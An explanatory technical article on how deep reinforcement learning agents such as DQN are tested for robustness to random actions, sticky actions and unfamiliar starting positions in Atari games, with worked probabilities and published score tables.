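# Robustness of deep reinforcement learning policies to state perturbations: Atari and robot control in the mid-2010s

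## Policies, states and the kinds of perturbation

In deep reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Its rule for choosing an action from what it observes is called its policy, and a neural network computes that choice. Between about 2013 and 2018, researchers did much of this work on Atari 2600 video games and on simulated or physical robots. An agent gathers its own training data by acting, so once its policy is good at a game, it tends to revisit the same narrow range of situations, and a high score shows only that it can handle those. Researchers who work on robustness to state perturbations study what happens when something moves the agent into a state it would not have reached by following its policy undisturbed.

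### A game as a decision process

In the Atari game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine and fires torpedoes at enemies. Researchers model such a game as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, and dynamics that give the probability of each next state s′ given the current state s and action a. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on nothing earlier than s and a. In Seaquest, the state is the content of the console's memory, which determines the positions of the submarine, enemies and torpedoes. The actions are the joystick positions and the fire button, and the reward is the change in score.

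The agent sees only the screen, not that memory, and a single screen cannot show which way an enemy is moving. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) therefore used the last four screens as a stand-in for the state, shrinking each to 84 by 84 greyscale pixels and giving the network all four at once.

The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of future rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. An agent that knew the best achievable Q would need no further planning, because it could choose the action with the highest value in each state.

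Mnih and colleagues' deep Q-network (DQN) estimates this function with a neural network with one output for each action. It learns from a consistency condition called the Bellman equation, under which the value of an action should equal the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state. As the agent plays, it stores each transition (state, action, reward, next state) in a memory of the most recent million frames. It then draws 32 stored transitions at random and computes a target y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) for each, where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. If the game ended on that transition, the target is just r. The agent adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between y and its current estimate Q(s, a). Drawing transitions at random breaks up the strong correlation between consecutive frames. *Revisiting the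 Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) summarises a later version of DQN, which improves stability by computing the target with a second copy of the network that changes less often.

The value estimates can follow events on the screen quite closely. In one stretch of Seaquest, Mnih and colleagues found that the predicted value jumped when an enemy appeared, peaked as the agent's torpedo was about to hit, and dropped back once the enemy was gone.

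An agent that always took the action with the highest estimated value would never test its estimates for the other actions. DQN therefore used an ε-greedy rule, under which the agent takes a uniformly random action with probability ε and the action with the highest estimated value otherwise. Mnih and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and kept it there for the remaining nine million, so about one action in ten was random for most of DQN's training.

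### Why a high score may mean little

The Atari console had no source of randomness. Hausknecht and Stone (2015) explain in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* that games instead computed pseudo-random numbers from a seed fixed in the cartridge, drawing one number per frame, including during the title screen. People take varying amounts of time to start playing, so the sequence had reached a different point each time they played. A program that always begins on the same frame gets the same numbers each time.

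The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) is the software in which agents play Atari games. In its original form, nearly every game began in the same state, and the same actions always led to the same outcome. An agent could therefore score well by open-loop control, playing a fixed sequence of actions and ignoring the screen. Agents received no extra reward for closed-loop control, in which they respond to what they observe.

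Machado and colleagues describe an algorithm, the Brute, that exploits the games' determinism. It records every history of actions and observations it has experienced, gives each history its own value, and follows the best one found so far, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better one. Because nothing varies, trying an action once after a given history is enough to learn its exact result. The Brute cannot carry a value over from one situation to a similar one. After 50 million frames it still averaged 1,432 points in Space Invaders against DQN's 673, and 6,909 in Asterix against 3,501. It scored lower than DQN in the other three games in the comparison, including Seaquest (621 against 1,397). Someone who saw only the Space Invaders scores would have wrongly concluded that the Brute was the better player.

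None of this proves that DQN had memorised anything. Mnih and colleagues argued that it could not rely on a fixed sequence, because they scored it while it was still taking some random actions. They contrasted it with an earlier evolutionary method that depended on finding one exploitable sequence of states. Their argument rules out the simplest kind of memorisation, but it doesn't show how far DQN could stray from its usual path before it chose badly. Testing that requires disturbing it deliberately.

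### Five places to disturb an agent

Play repeats a loop in which the game is in some state, the screen displays it, the policy picks an action, the console carries it out, and the dynamics produce the next state. A disturbance can enter this loop at five places.

A perturbation can change the agent's action, so that the agent chooses to fire but the submarine moves left. It can also change the starting state, so that the agent takes over partway through a game it has not been playing. Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, took such starting positions from a person's play. An experimenter can also edit the contents of the state, for example by removing one enemy and leaving everything else alone, or change the dynamics, for example by halving the speed of torpedoes. Finally, the experimenter can alter the observation by changing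 some of the pixels the network receives without changing the game's memory.

Recent classifications divide the loop slightly differently. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than sixty tasks for testing robustness, distinguishes disturbances of the observation, the action and the environment, with the last covering changes to both a robot's body and its surroundings. It also includes corrupted rewards, which affect an agent during learning but not a finished policy, because the policy does not use the reward when it acts. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) sorts methods by which part of the decision process they alter, and defines a test as running a trained policy under the same kind of alteration. For the Atari work, it is useful to separate starting states and edited contents from the dynamics, because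 experimenters varied the first two while keeping the rules of the game fixed.

The first four kinds of disturbance change the true state. A new starting position or an edited memory changes it immediately. A replaced action or an altered rule changes it one step later, since the next state depends on the action carried out and the rule that processes it. In an observation perturbation, by contrast, the agent chooses its action from a false state while the environment moves on from the true one. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) formalises this case, and later work on the same model, such as *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026), still uses this definition.

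Altered pixels can still harm the true state through the agent's actions. If they lead it to steer the submarine into an enemy, the next true state is one it would otherwise have avoided. The best action stays the same when only the pixels change, so a changed choice usually points to a fault in the policy. A change to the state itself may change the best action. It may also change the best achievable score, since an agent placed in a nearly lost game will score badly however well it plays.

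There is also some evidence that robustness to one kind of perturbation does not carry over to another. *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022) reports tests of the same simulated-control agents with disturbed actions, observations and dynamics. All the agents tolerated disturbed actions to some degree, but they were more susceptible to disturbed observations and dynamics. Exploration may be part of the reason, because agents that try random actions during training get practice at recovering from them.

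### Random and worst-case disturbance

At any of these places the disturbance can be random, drawn from a distribution without regard to the agent, or worst-case, chosen to reduce the agent's reward. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) studies two worst-case disturbances to actions. In the first, the agent's action is replaced with probability α, as in ε-greedy, but an adversary picks the replacement instead of it being random. In the second, for continuous actions such as motor forces, the adversary adds a disturbance to the chosen action.

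A worst-case perturbation is always the worst within set limits. For observations, the limit is a set of false states that the adversary may show for each true one, typically those close to it. Within such limits, chosen perturbations can be far more harmful than random ones. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, found that changes too small to interfere with human perception significantly reduced the performance of trained policies. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, found chosen changes an order of magnitude more effective than random noise. A policy that withstands noise may therefore still be easy to fool. An adversary's success also gives no estimate of how often such an input would occur by chance.

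### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

Disturbances that enter at the same point can produce states that differ in how unfamiliar they are to the agent. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) divides states into three classes to capture this difference. On-policy states are those the agent meets, with more than some negligible probability, when it follows its own policy from the normal start. Off-policy states are those the agent does not normally visit but some other policy could reach from the same start. Unreachable states are valid states of the game that no policy can reach from the normal start. Witty, Lee and colleagues then tested agents in an editable copy of the Atari game Amidar.

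A simplified, five-by-five version of their gridworld shows all three. The agent always starts at the left end of the middle row, and the goal is at the right end. Every move takes the agent one column to the right and may also take it up or down one row. Suppose it has learned to go straight across. N marks the on-policy squares, F the off-policy squares and U the unreachable ones.

```
         col 1  col 2  col 3  col 4  col 5
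row 1      U      U      F      F      F
row 2      U      F      F      F      F
row 3      N      N      N      N      N
row 4      U      F      F      F      F
row 5      U      U      F      F      F
```

Five squares are on-policy and fourteen are off-policy. The other six are unreachable because the agent cannot move left or climb two rows in one step. An agent placed in the top left corner, which is unreachable, can still collect the full reward because it has four moves to come down two rows. From the top of column 4, an off-policy square, it has one move left and cannot get to the goal whatever it does, so we would learn nothing about the policy from a raw score there.

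Witty and colleagues define a grade of generalization for each of the three classes of states. In each grade, the agent's estimate of its return must be close to its actual return, and that return must be close to the best possible. They call success "repetition" in on-policy states, "interpolation" in off-policy states, and "extrapolation" in unreachable states. Repetition is the weakest grade, and it is what an ordinary test in the training environment measures.

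Random actions and positions from human play generally produce off-policy states, and editing a state's contents can produce unreachable ones. Other disturbances don't fit this scheme. An altered screen may not correspond to any state of the game. Changed dynamics also fall outside the scheme, and Witty and colleagues would rather call that case transfer learning, since a familiar state may now require a different action.

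### What the agent had already met

An agent may have already seen an off-policy state during training. The classes describe where the finished policy goes, but during training the agent also took random actions and followed every earlier, worse version of the policy. In the gridworld, an agent that only kept a table of values could visit all nineteen reachable squares during training and then pass any off-policy test, and few people would say it had generalized. Only the unreachable squares are certain to be new, provided training always began from the normal start.

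It therefore matters, for every test, whether the disturbance was larger than, or different from, what the agent met in training. For example, Mnih and colleagues evaluated DQN with ε at 0.05, half the rate of random actions used for most of its training. That test could expose an agent that replayed a fixed sequence of actions, but it could not show that DQN coped with a kind of disturbance absent from its training.

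*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applies the same question to dynamics. The researchers varied parameters of the environment and separated test values similar to those in training from values outside the training range. They also use the terms interpolation and extrapolation, but to describe distance from the training parameters, so their usage does not match Witty and colleagues'. Failure inside the training range is more damaging than failure outside it, and success there is less impressive.

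| Where the disturbance enters | What the researchers varied | Representative study |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Random and repeated actions in Atari games | Hausknecht and Stone |
| Starting state | Atari positions taken from a person's play | Nair and colleagues |
| Contents of the state | Enemies and track segments in Amidar | Witty and colleagues |
| Dynamics | Parameters of the environment | *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* |
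| Observation | Small, deliberately chosen changes to the network's input | Huang and colleagues |

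## Random and repeated actions in Atari evaluation

An experimenter can push an Atari agent off its usual path by replacing some of its actions with random ones or by making the console repeat an earlier action. Random actions came first because DQN already took them to explore, and its developers kept some of them when they scored it.

### Scoring DQN in 2013 and 2015

Mnih and colleagues scored DQN at ε = 0.05 by running the policy for a fixed number of steps and reporting its average score per episode. Each progress check during training lasted 10,000 steps.

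Mnih and colleagues used this procedure partly because earlier Atari researchers had used it, and they also presented it as evidence that DQN was not replaying a fixed sequence of actions. They contrasted DQN with HyperNEAT, which evolves neural networks by selection and mutation instead of adjusting one network's weights by gradient descent. HyperNEAT's policies were deterministic, always giving the same action for the same observation, and they got the same score every time. Mnih and colleagues doubted that such policies would still work under random perturbations, so they listed only the score from HyperNEAT's best episode.

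DQN's average score beat HyperNEAT's best episode in six of the seven games, though only narrowly in Q\*bert (1,952 against 1,800). In Space Invaders, DQN averaged 581 against HyperNEAT's best of 1,720. DQN's scores varied a good deal under this procedure, and its best Q\*bert episode reached 4,500, more than twice its average.

In 2015 the same team, at the AI company DeepMind, published a larger study whose scores became a common point of comparison. According to *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (2015), the DeepMind team trained one agent per game for 200 million frames and averaged the score of its best policy over 30 evaluation episodes. The team started each training and evaluation episode with 1 to 30 no-ops, or do-nothing actions, to keep the agent from overfitting to the console's determinism.

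A reader cannot tell how much of a score was luck when there is only one training run per game. Picking the best policy also hides any instability in the learning. Later researchers began to average the scores of five separately trained agents, using the final network of each.

### How much disturbance ε = 0.05 amounts to

Atari games run at 60 frames per second, so five minutes of play takes 18,000 frames. DQN chooses an action on every fourth frame and repeats it in between, which gives 4,500 decisions. At ε = 0.05, an average of 225 of these are chosen at random. Sometimes the random choice is the same as the greedy choice, the action with the highest estimated value. In a game with 18 actions this happens one time in 18, so about 212 decisions differ from the greedy choice. In a game with four actions, about 169 do.

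These deviations are short and scattered. A random draw comes once every 20 decisions on average, or every 1.3 seconds. Two in a row occur about 11 times in a five-minute episode, and three in a row about once every two episodes. The agent therefore regains control almost immediately, usually before the game has moved far from where it would otherwise have been.

At the training value of 0.1, the same five minutes would contain about 450 random draws, including about 45 cases of two in a row and four or five of three in a row. Training had therefore exposed DQN to everything in the test, and more often.

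DQN's learning rule also let it learn from the hundreds of thousands of random actions it took during training. The rule's target uses the value of the best next action, whatever the agent actually does next. When a random action led to an unplanned state, DQN could therefore learn how best to continue from there. DQN had also trained with the no-op starts used in 2015, so they were no less familiar.

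A more demanding test would score the trained network at ε values from 0 to well above 0.1 and plot how fast the score falls. The 2013 paper reports final scores only at ε = 0.05.

### Smaller values of ε in later papers

Other researchers soon scored their agents with far fewer random actions. In *Prioritized Experience Replay*, Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015) made agents learn more often from stored transitions where their value estimates were furthest off. They applied the method to the 2015 version of DQN and to Double DQN, a successor that reduces DQN's tendency to overestimate values.

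For the final scores, they averaged 100 runs of 30 minutes each from human starts, in which the agent takes over from a position recorded during a person's play. For checks during training, they ran the agent for 500,000 frames, or about 139 minutes, starting with up to 30 no-ops. The table shows the ε they used for each and the average number of random draws in a 30-minute run, assuming four frames per decision.

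| Agent | ε, human starts | Random draws in 30 minutes | ε, checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.05 | 1,350 | 0.05 |
| DQN with prioritised replay | 0.01 | 270 | 0.05 |
| Double DQN, with or without prioritised replay | 0.001 | 27 | 0.01 |

These differences complicate comparisons between agents. Schaul and colleagues report that prioritised replay improved on DQN in 41 of 49 games. In the tests from human starts, however, plain DQN took random actions five times as often as the version with prioritised replay, which may explain part of its disadvantage there. Their comparison on Double DQN avoids this problem because every version used the same ε.

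Even ε = 0.001 is enough to interrupt a fixed sequence of actions. At that setting, a five-minute episode contains 4.5 random draws on average, and only about one episode in 90 contains none. But four or five random draws per episode are a very weak test of an agent's ability to recover.

Machado and colleagues proposed dropping the separate test and scoring an agent on its last 100 training episodes, so that it has to perform well while it is still learning. For this reason, they lowered DQN's final ε to 0.01 in their own experiments. This procedure scores the agent under the same noise as in late training.

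### Why random actions can raise a score

Machado and colleagues note that ε-greedy policies tend to score higher than greedy ones in the ALE, even though they sometimes choose actions at random. They cite both the original benchmark results and the 2015 DQN study.

A likely explanation is that a greedy agent can get stuck in a loop. It always responds to the same four screens with the same action, and the console always responds to that action in the same way. If the agent's actions return the game to an earlier state, the same events repeat until the episode runs out of time.

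Suppose a game waits for the player to press fire before it launches a ball, and the network slightly overestimates the value of moving left on that screen. A greedy agent would press left against the wall for the rest of the episode. If only one of the 18 actions launches the ball, an ε-greedy agent has a chance of ε/18 of launching it at each decision. At ε = 0.05 this takes 360 decisions on average, or 24 seconds. At 0.01 it takes two minutes, and at 0.001 it takes 20 minutes, which is longer than many evaluation episodes.

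Random actions free the agent from loops but also cause mistakes, and a score at a single ε combines the two effects. If a score rises with added noise, the policy may have been stuck before, so the rise is not evidence that it recovers well from disturbance. Hausknecht and Stone suggested that an ε below 0.05 could give higher scores. This is compatible with ε-greedy play outscoring greedy play, because the best ε for a game may be small but not zero.

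### Disturbing agents that had memorised

Hausknecht and Stone compared ways of adding randomness by applying them to two sets of HyperNEAT agents whose weaknesses they already knew. Memorizing-NEAT had evolved on fully deterministic games. Randomized-NEAT had evolved on the same games with a random action on 0.5% of frames, and scored lower but tolerated randomness better. They thought the ideal disturbance would lower memorizing-NEAT's scores without changing randomized-NEAT's.

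They tried three disturbances on 61 games:

- **No-ops at the start.** The game began with between 0 and 499 no-ops, a delay of up to about eight seconds. The scores of memorizing-NEAT changed in every game except Pitfall, where it scored zero either way. But randomized-NEAT also did much worse, so Hausknecht and Stone thought this method might be too harsh.
- **Random actions.** On each frame, a random action replaced the agent's choice with probability ε. Even ε = 0.005 drastically reduced the scores of memorizing-NEAT.
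- **Repeated actions.** With probability ε, the game repeated the last requested action for an extra frame. This hurt memorizing-NEAT as much as random actions did and had very little effect on randomized-NEAT.

They concluded that repeated actions best met their aim. Only a policy that always picks the same action would escape the effect altogether.

Unlike much of the later work on repeated actions, Hausknecht and Stone's experiment tests finished policies, since it disturbs agents that have already evolved. Randomized-NEAT had evolved with random actions, so its tolerance of them is no more surprising than DQN's. Its results are still informative because it also tolerated repeated actions, which it had not encountered while evolving. However, evolving with random actions did not prepare it for a long delay at the start.

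The evidence is fairly coarse. Each result rests on a single evaluation of each game. To combine games with very different scoring scales, Hausknecht and Stone converted each score to a z-score, which is how many standard deviations it is above or below that game's average. The pooled results show which agent's performance fell more, but not how many points it lost in any one game.

They also pointed out a problem with building such noise into the ALE itself. If the software replaces an action without informing the agent, the agent may attribute the result to the wrong action, but informing the agent complicates the interface between the two. For random actions, they thought the least bad option was for researchers to agree on a standard ε, apply it themselves and report it.

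### How the Brute memorises a game

The Brute, the algorithm that outscored DQN in Space Invaders and Asterix, stores the histories it has experienced as a tree. The root is the start of the game, and each branch is an action and the observation and reward that followed, so each node represents all play up to that point.

At each node h, the Brute keeps a value for every action a. In a deterministic game, it calculates this value as

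q(h, a) = r + max q(h′, b),

where r is the reward, h′ is the history that results, and the maximum is over the actions b available there. An action that the Brute has never tried has a value of minus infinity, so it cannot win the maximum against one that has been tried. After each episode, the Brute works backwards from the last node to the root and updates the values along the path it has just played. Every value is then a score that the Brute knows it can obtain from that point, and so can only be equal to or below the best possible.

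The Brute breaks ties between equally valued actions at random, so it plays randomly once it reaches a new node, where all actions have the same value. At nodes it has already visited, the probability of a random action shrinks as the number of visits n grows. Machado and colleagues give this probability as 0.05/log(n + 1) in their description of the algorithm and 0.005/log(n + 2) in their list of settings. Under either formula, the Brute explores least near the start of the game because it passes through that part in every episode. Machado and colleagues reason that in most Atari games a single action matters less than the overall goal, so it is better to follow one promising line of play and branch off it rarely.

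Suppose that the first episode earns 100 points, 60 of them in the first 200 decisions. In the second episode, the Brute repeats those 200 decisions, collects the same 60 points, and then takes a random action. Every history after that is new, so it plays at random and earns another 70 points. The best value at the branching point rises from 40 to 70, and the value at the root rises from 100 to 130. The third episode starts by following the 130-point sequence of actions. If the new branch had earned only 20 points, the Brute would have returned to its original sequence.

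### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues proposed a standard rule, called sticky actions, to stop agents from exploiting determinism in this way. At each frame, the console has probability ς of repeating the action it carried out on the previous frame. Otherwise, it carries out the action the agent has just chosen. They set the stickiness ς to 0.25.

The added randomness had to meet three requirements. The action the console executes should depend only on the agent's chosen action and the last action executed. The randomness should not make games harder for algorithms that do not rely on determinism. It should also be easy to add to the ALE without altering the underlying console emulator.

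The length of the delay follows from the definition. Suppose the agent switches from left to right and keeps choosing right. On each frame, the console stays on left with probability ς and switches with probability 1 − ς. For left to repeat exactly k times before the switch, the console has to stay k times and then switch once, so the probability is

ς × ς × … × ς × (1 − ς) = ς^k (1 − ς).

The definition implies that a new action starts k frames late with probability ς^k(1 − ς). At ς = 0.25, three quarters of new actions start on time, about 19% start one frame late, 5% two frames late and 1% three frames late. The average delay is ς/(1 − ς), or a third of a frame. The 2017 preprint swaps ς and 1 − ς in the formula, printing (1 − ς)^k ς, which would mean that only a quarter of new actions start on time.

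Sticky actions disturb an agent less than the 25% figure suggests. Machado and colleagues had their agents choose an action every five frames, and the chance that a new action has still not started after five frames is 0.25^5, or about one in a thousand. The agent therefore carries out nearly every action it chooses, though sometimes slightly late. Stickiness has no effect when the agent chooses the same action twice in a row.

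A slightly late action can disrupt the Brute. Suppose its best line of play contains 20 changes of action, each with a 0.75 chance of taking effect on time. The chance that all 20 do is 0.75^20, or about one in 300. Once a delay changes what appears on the screen, the Brute may have no record of the resulting history, in which case it goes back to playing at random.

### Scores with and without stickiness

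Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with DQN and with Sarsa(λ) + Blob-PROST, a learning algorithm that estimates each action's value as a weighted sum of hand-designed screen features. They trained each algorithm for 50 million frames, separately at ς = 0 and ς = 0.25. The table gives average scores over the last 100 training episodes, across 24 runs for the Brute and Sarsa and five for DQN.

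| Game | Brute, ς = 0 | Brute, ς = 0.25 | Sarsa, ς = 0 | Sarsa, ς = 0.25 | DQN, ς = 0 | DQN, ς = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

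The Brute lost 96% of its score in Asterix and 90% in Space Invaders. Its scores with sticky actions were close to those of an agent that presses buttons at random. Mnih and colleagues reported random-play scores of 354 in Beam Rider, 110 in Seaquest and 179 in Space Invaders, though under somewhat different conditions.

DQN's score fell by 11% in Asterix and hardly changed in the other games. Sarsa's fell more, by about 18% in Asterix and 19% in Space Invaders. Chance is unlikely to explain the Space Invaders drop, because Sarsa's scores there varied little between runs. Machado and colleagues nonetheless call the Brute the only algorithm that sticky actions affected substantially, which is fair given how much larger its 90% loss was. They also ran DQN and Sarsa with sticky actions on 60 games and compared the results with scores published by others. They saw lower scores for the two algorithms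 only in Breakout, Gopher and Pong.

Machado et al. took the comparison as evidence that sticky actions let researchers measure an agent's robustness to perturbation, but the design supports a narrower conclusion. The agents in the ς = 0.25 columns trained with sticky actions from the beginning, so DQN's score of 3,123 in Asterix comes from networks that had 50 million frames to adapt to delays. The table shows that DQN can learn a game with unreliable controls and that the Brute cannot. Testing whether DQN's finished policy for the deterministic game would still perform well with sticky actions would require training it at ς = 0, stopping the learning, and then scoring it at ς = 0.25.

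### Random and sticky actions in Q\*bert

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and loses a life by jumping off the edge. Machado and colleagues use the game to explain why they preferred sticky actions to random ones.

Suppose the character is standing on an edge cube and 4 of the 18 actions would take it over the side. If the agent acts randomly with probability ε = 0.05, each decision there carries a 0.05 × 4/18, or about 1.1%, risk of a random fall, however well the agent chooses. The agent can reduce this risk only by spending less time at the edge, so this noise can change which policy is best.

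Sticky actions can only disturb an agent by repeating the previous action, so the agent can protect itself by acting early. For example, an agent hopping towards an edge can choose a no-op while the character is still in the air. If it does so four frames before landing, the chance that the console is still repeating the jump on landing is 0.25^4, or 0.4%, and each additional frame divides that chance by four.

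Machado and colleagues contrast this with a random delay, in which the console would finish the old action even if the agent had since chosen another. They also considered giving each action a random duration, as OpenAI's Gym, a library of reinforcement learning tasks, did at the time. Each new action then starts without delay, but the agent cannot respond to events until its current action ends.

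Random starting positions leave the agent in full control of its actions, but the game is deterministic after the start. In Q\*bert, an agent can still exploit bugs with a perfectly timed sequence of moves.

### Agents that memorise and still withstand noise

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) challenged these methods more strongly in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They showed that an agent can do well with random starts or sticky actions even when it has memorised its training environment so thoroughly that it fails elsewhere.

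They used small mazes instead of Atari games because they could generate as many mazes as they wanted. An agent moves around a maze, collecting objects with positive rewards and avoiding those with negative ones. The best possible score is 2.1 in every maze. They trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes using A3C, an algorithm in which many copies of the agent play in parallel and update one shared network. They then scored the agents on mazes not used in training.

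On the simplest type of maze, agents with convolutional networks, which DQN also uses, scored 2.1 in training whether they trained on 10 mazes or 10,000. In new mazes, those trained on 10,000 still averaged 2.1, while those trained on 10 averaged −0.1.

To test how much an agent could memorise, Zhang and colleagues flipped the sign of each object's reward with some probability in each training maze, and kept the result fixed whenever that maze came up again. At a probability of 0.5, an object's appearance no longer indicates whether it is good or bad, so an agent can do well only by remembering each maze. With 1,000 mazes scrambled this way, agents still averaged 2.0 in training but −0.1 in new mazes.

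Zhang and colleagues then tested whether added randomness would prevent memorisation. They trained agents with sticky actions at ς = 0.25, with random starting positions within the maze, and with both. Scores in new mazes improved a little, but the agents could still memorise scrambled mazes almost perfectly. The policies were also stochastic, drawing each action from a probability distribution, and this had not prevented memorisation either.

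Finally, Zhang and colleagues used the same disturbances as a test, training agents without sticky actions or random starts and then adding these when scoring the agents on their training mazes. Agents that failed badly in new mazes still scored well. They also varied the stickiness between 0 and 1, and agents trained on 10 mazes scored nearly the same as those trained on 10,000. Unlike the Atari comparison, which retrained the agents, this experiment tests finished policies, though in a much simpler environment and with a different algorithm.

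The two sets of results are compatible because the agents had memorised different things. The Brute memorises a sequence of actions, which becomes useless after one delayed action. Zhang and colleagues' agents had in effect memorised the layout of each maze. An agent that recognises a maze and remembers where the good objects are can continue from wherever a repeated action or a random start has put it, and fails only when the maze is new. Sticky actions therefore expose an agent that ignores the screen, but can miss one that recognises a specific layout.

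Zhang and colleagues accept that sticky actions expose algorithms like the Brute, but they recommend keeping separate environments for training and testing even when the environment is noisy.

The objection applies less clearly to an ordinary Atari score. An Atari agent is usually trained and tested on the same game, so it doesn't face unseen mazes, and memorizing the layout is a legitimate way to play well. The objection matters when someone treats a good score under sticky actions as evidence that the agent has learned a more general skill, such as avoiding enemies wherever they appear.

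Later work moved towards separate test environments. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which uses CoinRun, a platform game with many levels, agrees with an earlier paper that failing to separate training and test environments had contributed to the neglect of methods to reduce overfitting. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) looks for memorisation in continuous tasks and finds more pronounced overfitting when agents observe natural images. Neither result supports using sticky actions to test whether agents have memorised layouts.

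### Evaluation practice since 2018

Sticky actions became common. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement learning research, turned them on by default. Its developers compared DQN with Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to DQN, and found that sticky actions usually lowered scores, though they appeared to raise Rainbow's score in Space Invaders. Rainbow stayed ahead of DQN with or without sticky actions.

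*First return, then explore* (2020), which presents the exploration algorithm Go-Explore, reports that many recent papers still relied on the older no-op starts even though the research community had recommended sticky actions. It notes that no-op starts give only 30 possible starting states, which makes memorisation harder but still possible. The paper uses no-op starts and sticky actions together so that its test is at least as hard as those in other recent papers.

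Researchers have still not settled on one evaluation procedure. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, they usually use either a small ε or a greedy policy, depending on the benchmark. The book also lists no-op starts, human starts, sticky actions, episode length and the number of frames per decision as choices that can change a reported Atari score. Scores for the same game are therefore comparable only if researchers made the same choices on all these points.

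## Starting Atari agents from unfamiliar positions

A random or repeated action displaces an agent only slightly before it regains control. Experimenters can move it further by changing where the episode begins, as Atari researchers have done with no-op starts and human starts.

### No-op starts

At 60 frames per second, 30 do-nothing actions last half a second, or two seconds if the console repeats each one for four frames. In that time the enemies move a little and the game generates a few more pseudo-random numbers, but the agent still starts at the beginning of the game with all its lives. The delay rarely produces a situation very different from those in ordinary play.

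Machado and colleagues note that the effect of no-op starts varies between games and that no-ops have no effect in Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road. They add that an algorithm like the Brute still performs well with no-op starts.

### One hundred positions from a professional's play

Nair and colleagues introduced human starts in *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* to measure how well an agent copes with states it may not have trained on. The paper presents Gorila, a version of DQN that spreads training over many machines. One hundred copies of the agent play separate copies of the game at the same time and record their experience. One hundred learning processes compute weight changes from these records, and a central store split across 31 machines applies the changes and sends out the new weights.

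The test started the agent from 100 positions in each of 49 games, chosen at random from a professional player's sessions. The agent played from each position until the game ended or the total reached 108,000 frames (30 minutes), including the frames the professional had already played. Only the points the agent earned itself counted. The no-op test instead averaged scores over 30 episodes of at most 18,000 frames (five minutes).

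They put all games on one scale with the formula

normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (professional − random),

so a player pressing random buttons gets 0 and the professional gets 100. The random player chose a new action ten times a second and began from the same states as the agents in each test.

DQN's normalised score was lower from human starts in 43 of the 49 games. The table shows the points and normalised scores for eight games.

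| Game | DQN points, no-op | DQN points, human | Professional, no-op | Professional, human | DQN normalised, no-op | DQN normalised, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 3,069 | 570 | 6,875 | 6,371 | 42.7 | 7.1 |
| Amidar | 740 | 133 | 1,676 | 1,540 | 43.9 | 8.0 |
| Zaxxon | 4,977 | 831 | 9,173 | 8,443 | 54.1 | 4.5 |
| Wizard of Wor | 3,393 | 246 | 4,757 | 4,556 | 67.5 | −14.9 |
| Freeway | 30.3 | 25.8 | 29.6 | 25.6 | 102.4 | 100.8 |
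| Robotank | 51.6 | 58.5 | 11.9 | 8.9 | 509 | 863 |
| Beam Rider | 6,846 | 8,672 | 5,775 | 14,961 | 119.8 | 57.2 |
| Assault | 3,359 | 3,332 | 1,496 | 629 | 246 | 685 |

### How much of the drop is due to unfamiliarity

Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017), in *Rainbow*, used both kinds of start and took the difference in scores as a measure of how far an agent had overfitted to its own trajectories. The difference between the DQN scores above is harder to interpret this way, because more than the starting position changed.

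The human baseline also changed, and in some games this accounts for most of the difference. In Beam Rider, DQN earned 27% more points from human starts, but its normalised score halved because the professional's score rose so much, probably because of the longer time limit. In Assault, DQN's points hardly changed, but its normalised score nearly tripled. The new baseline also raised DQN's normalised score in Robotank, where its 58.5 points came to 863 but would have come to 578 with the gap between professional and random player from the no-op test. In Video Pinball, the professional scored less than the random player from human starts, so earning more points lowers an agent's normalised score.

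A late start can also leave fewer points to win. Machado and colleagues give the example of Pong, where a player can score 21 points in a full game but not from a position late in the match. The same seems to have happened in Freeway, where DQN's points fell by 15% and the professional's by 14%. The similar drops suggest that part of the game was already over and that DQN played the rest about as well as before.

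Neither explanation works for the first four games in the table, where DQN really did play badly. Its points fell by 81% to 93%, although it had up to six times as long to play, while the professional's fell by only 4% to 8%. In Wizard of Wor, the random player averaged 804 points from the same positions where DQN averaged 246, so the positions were not hopeless.

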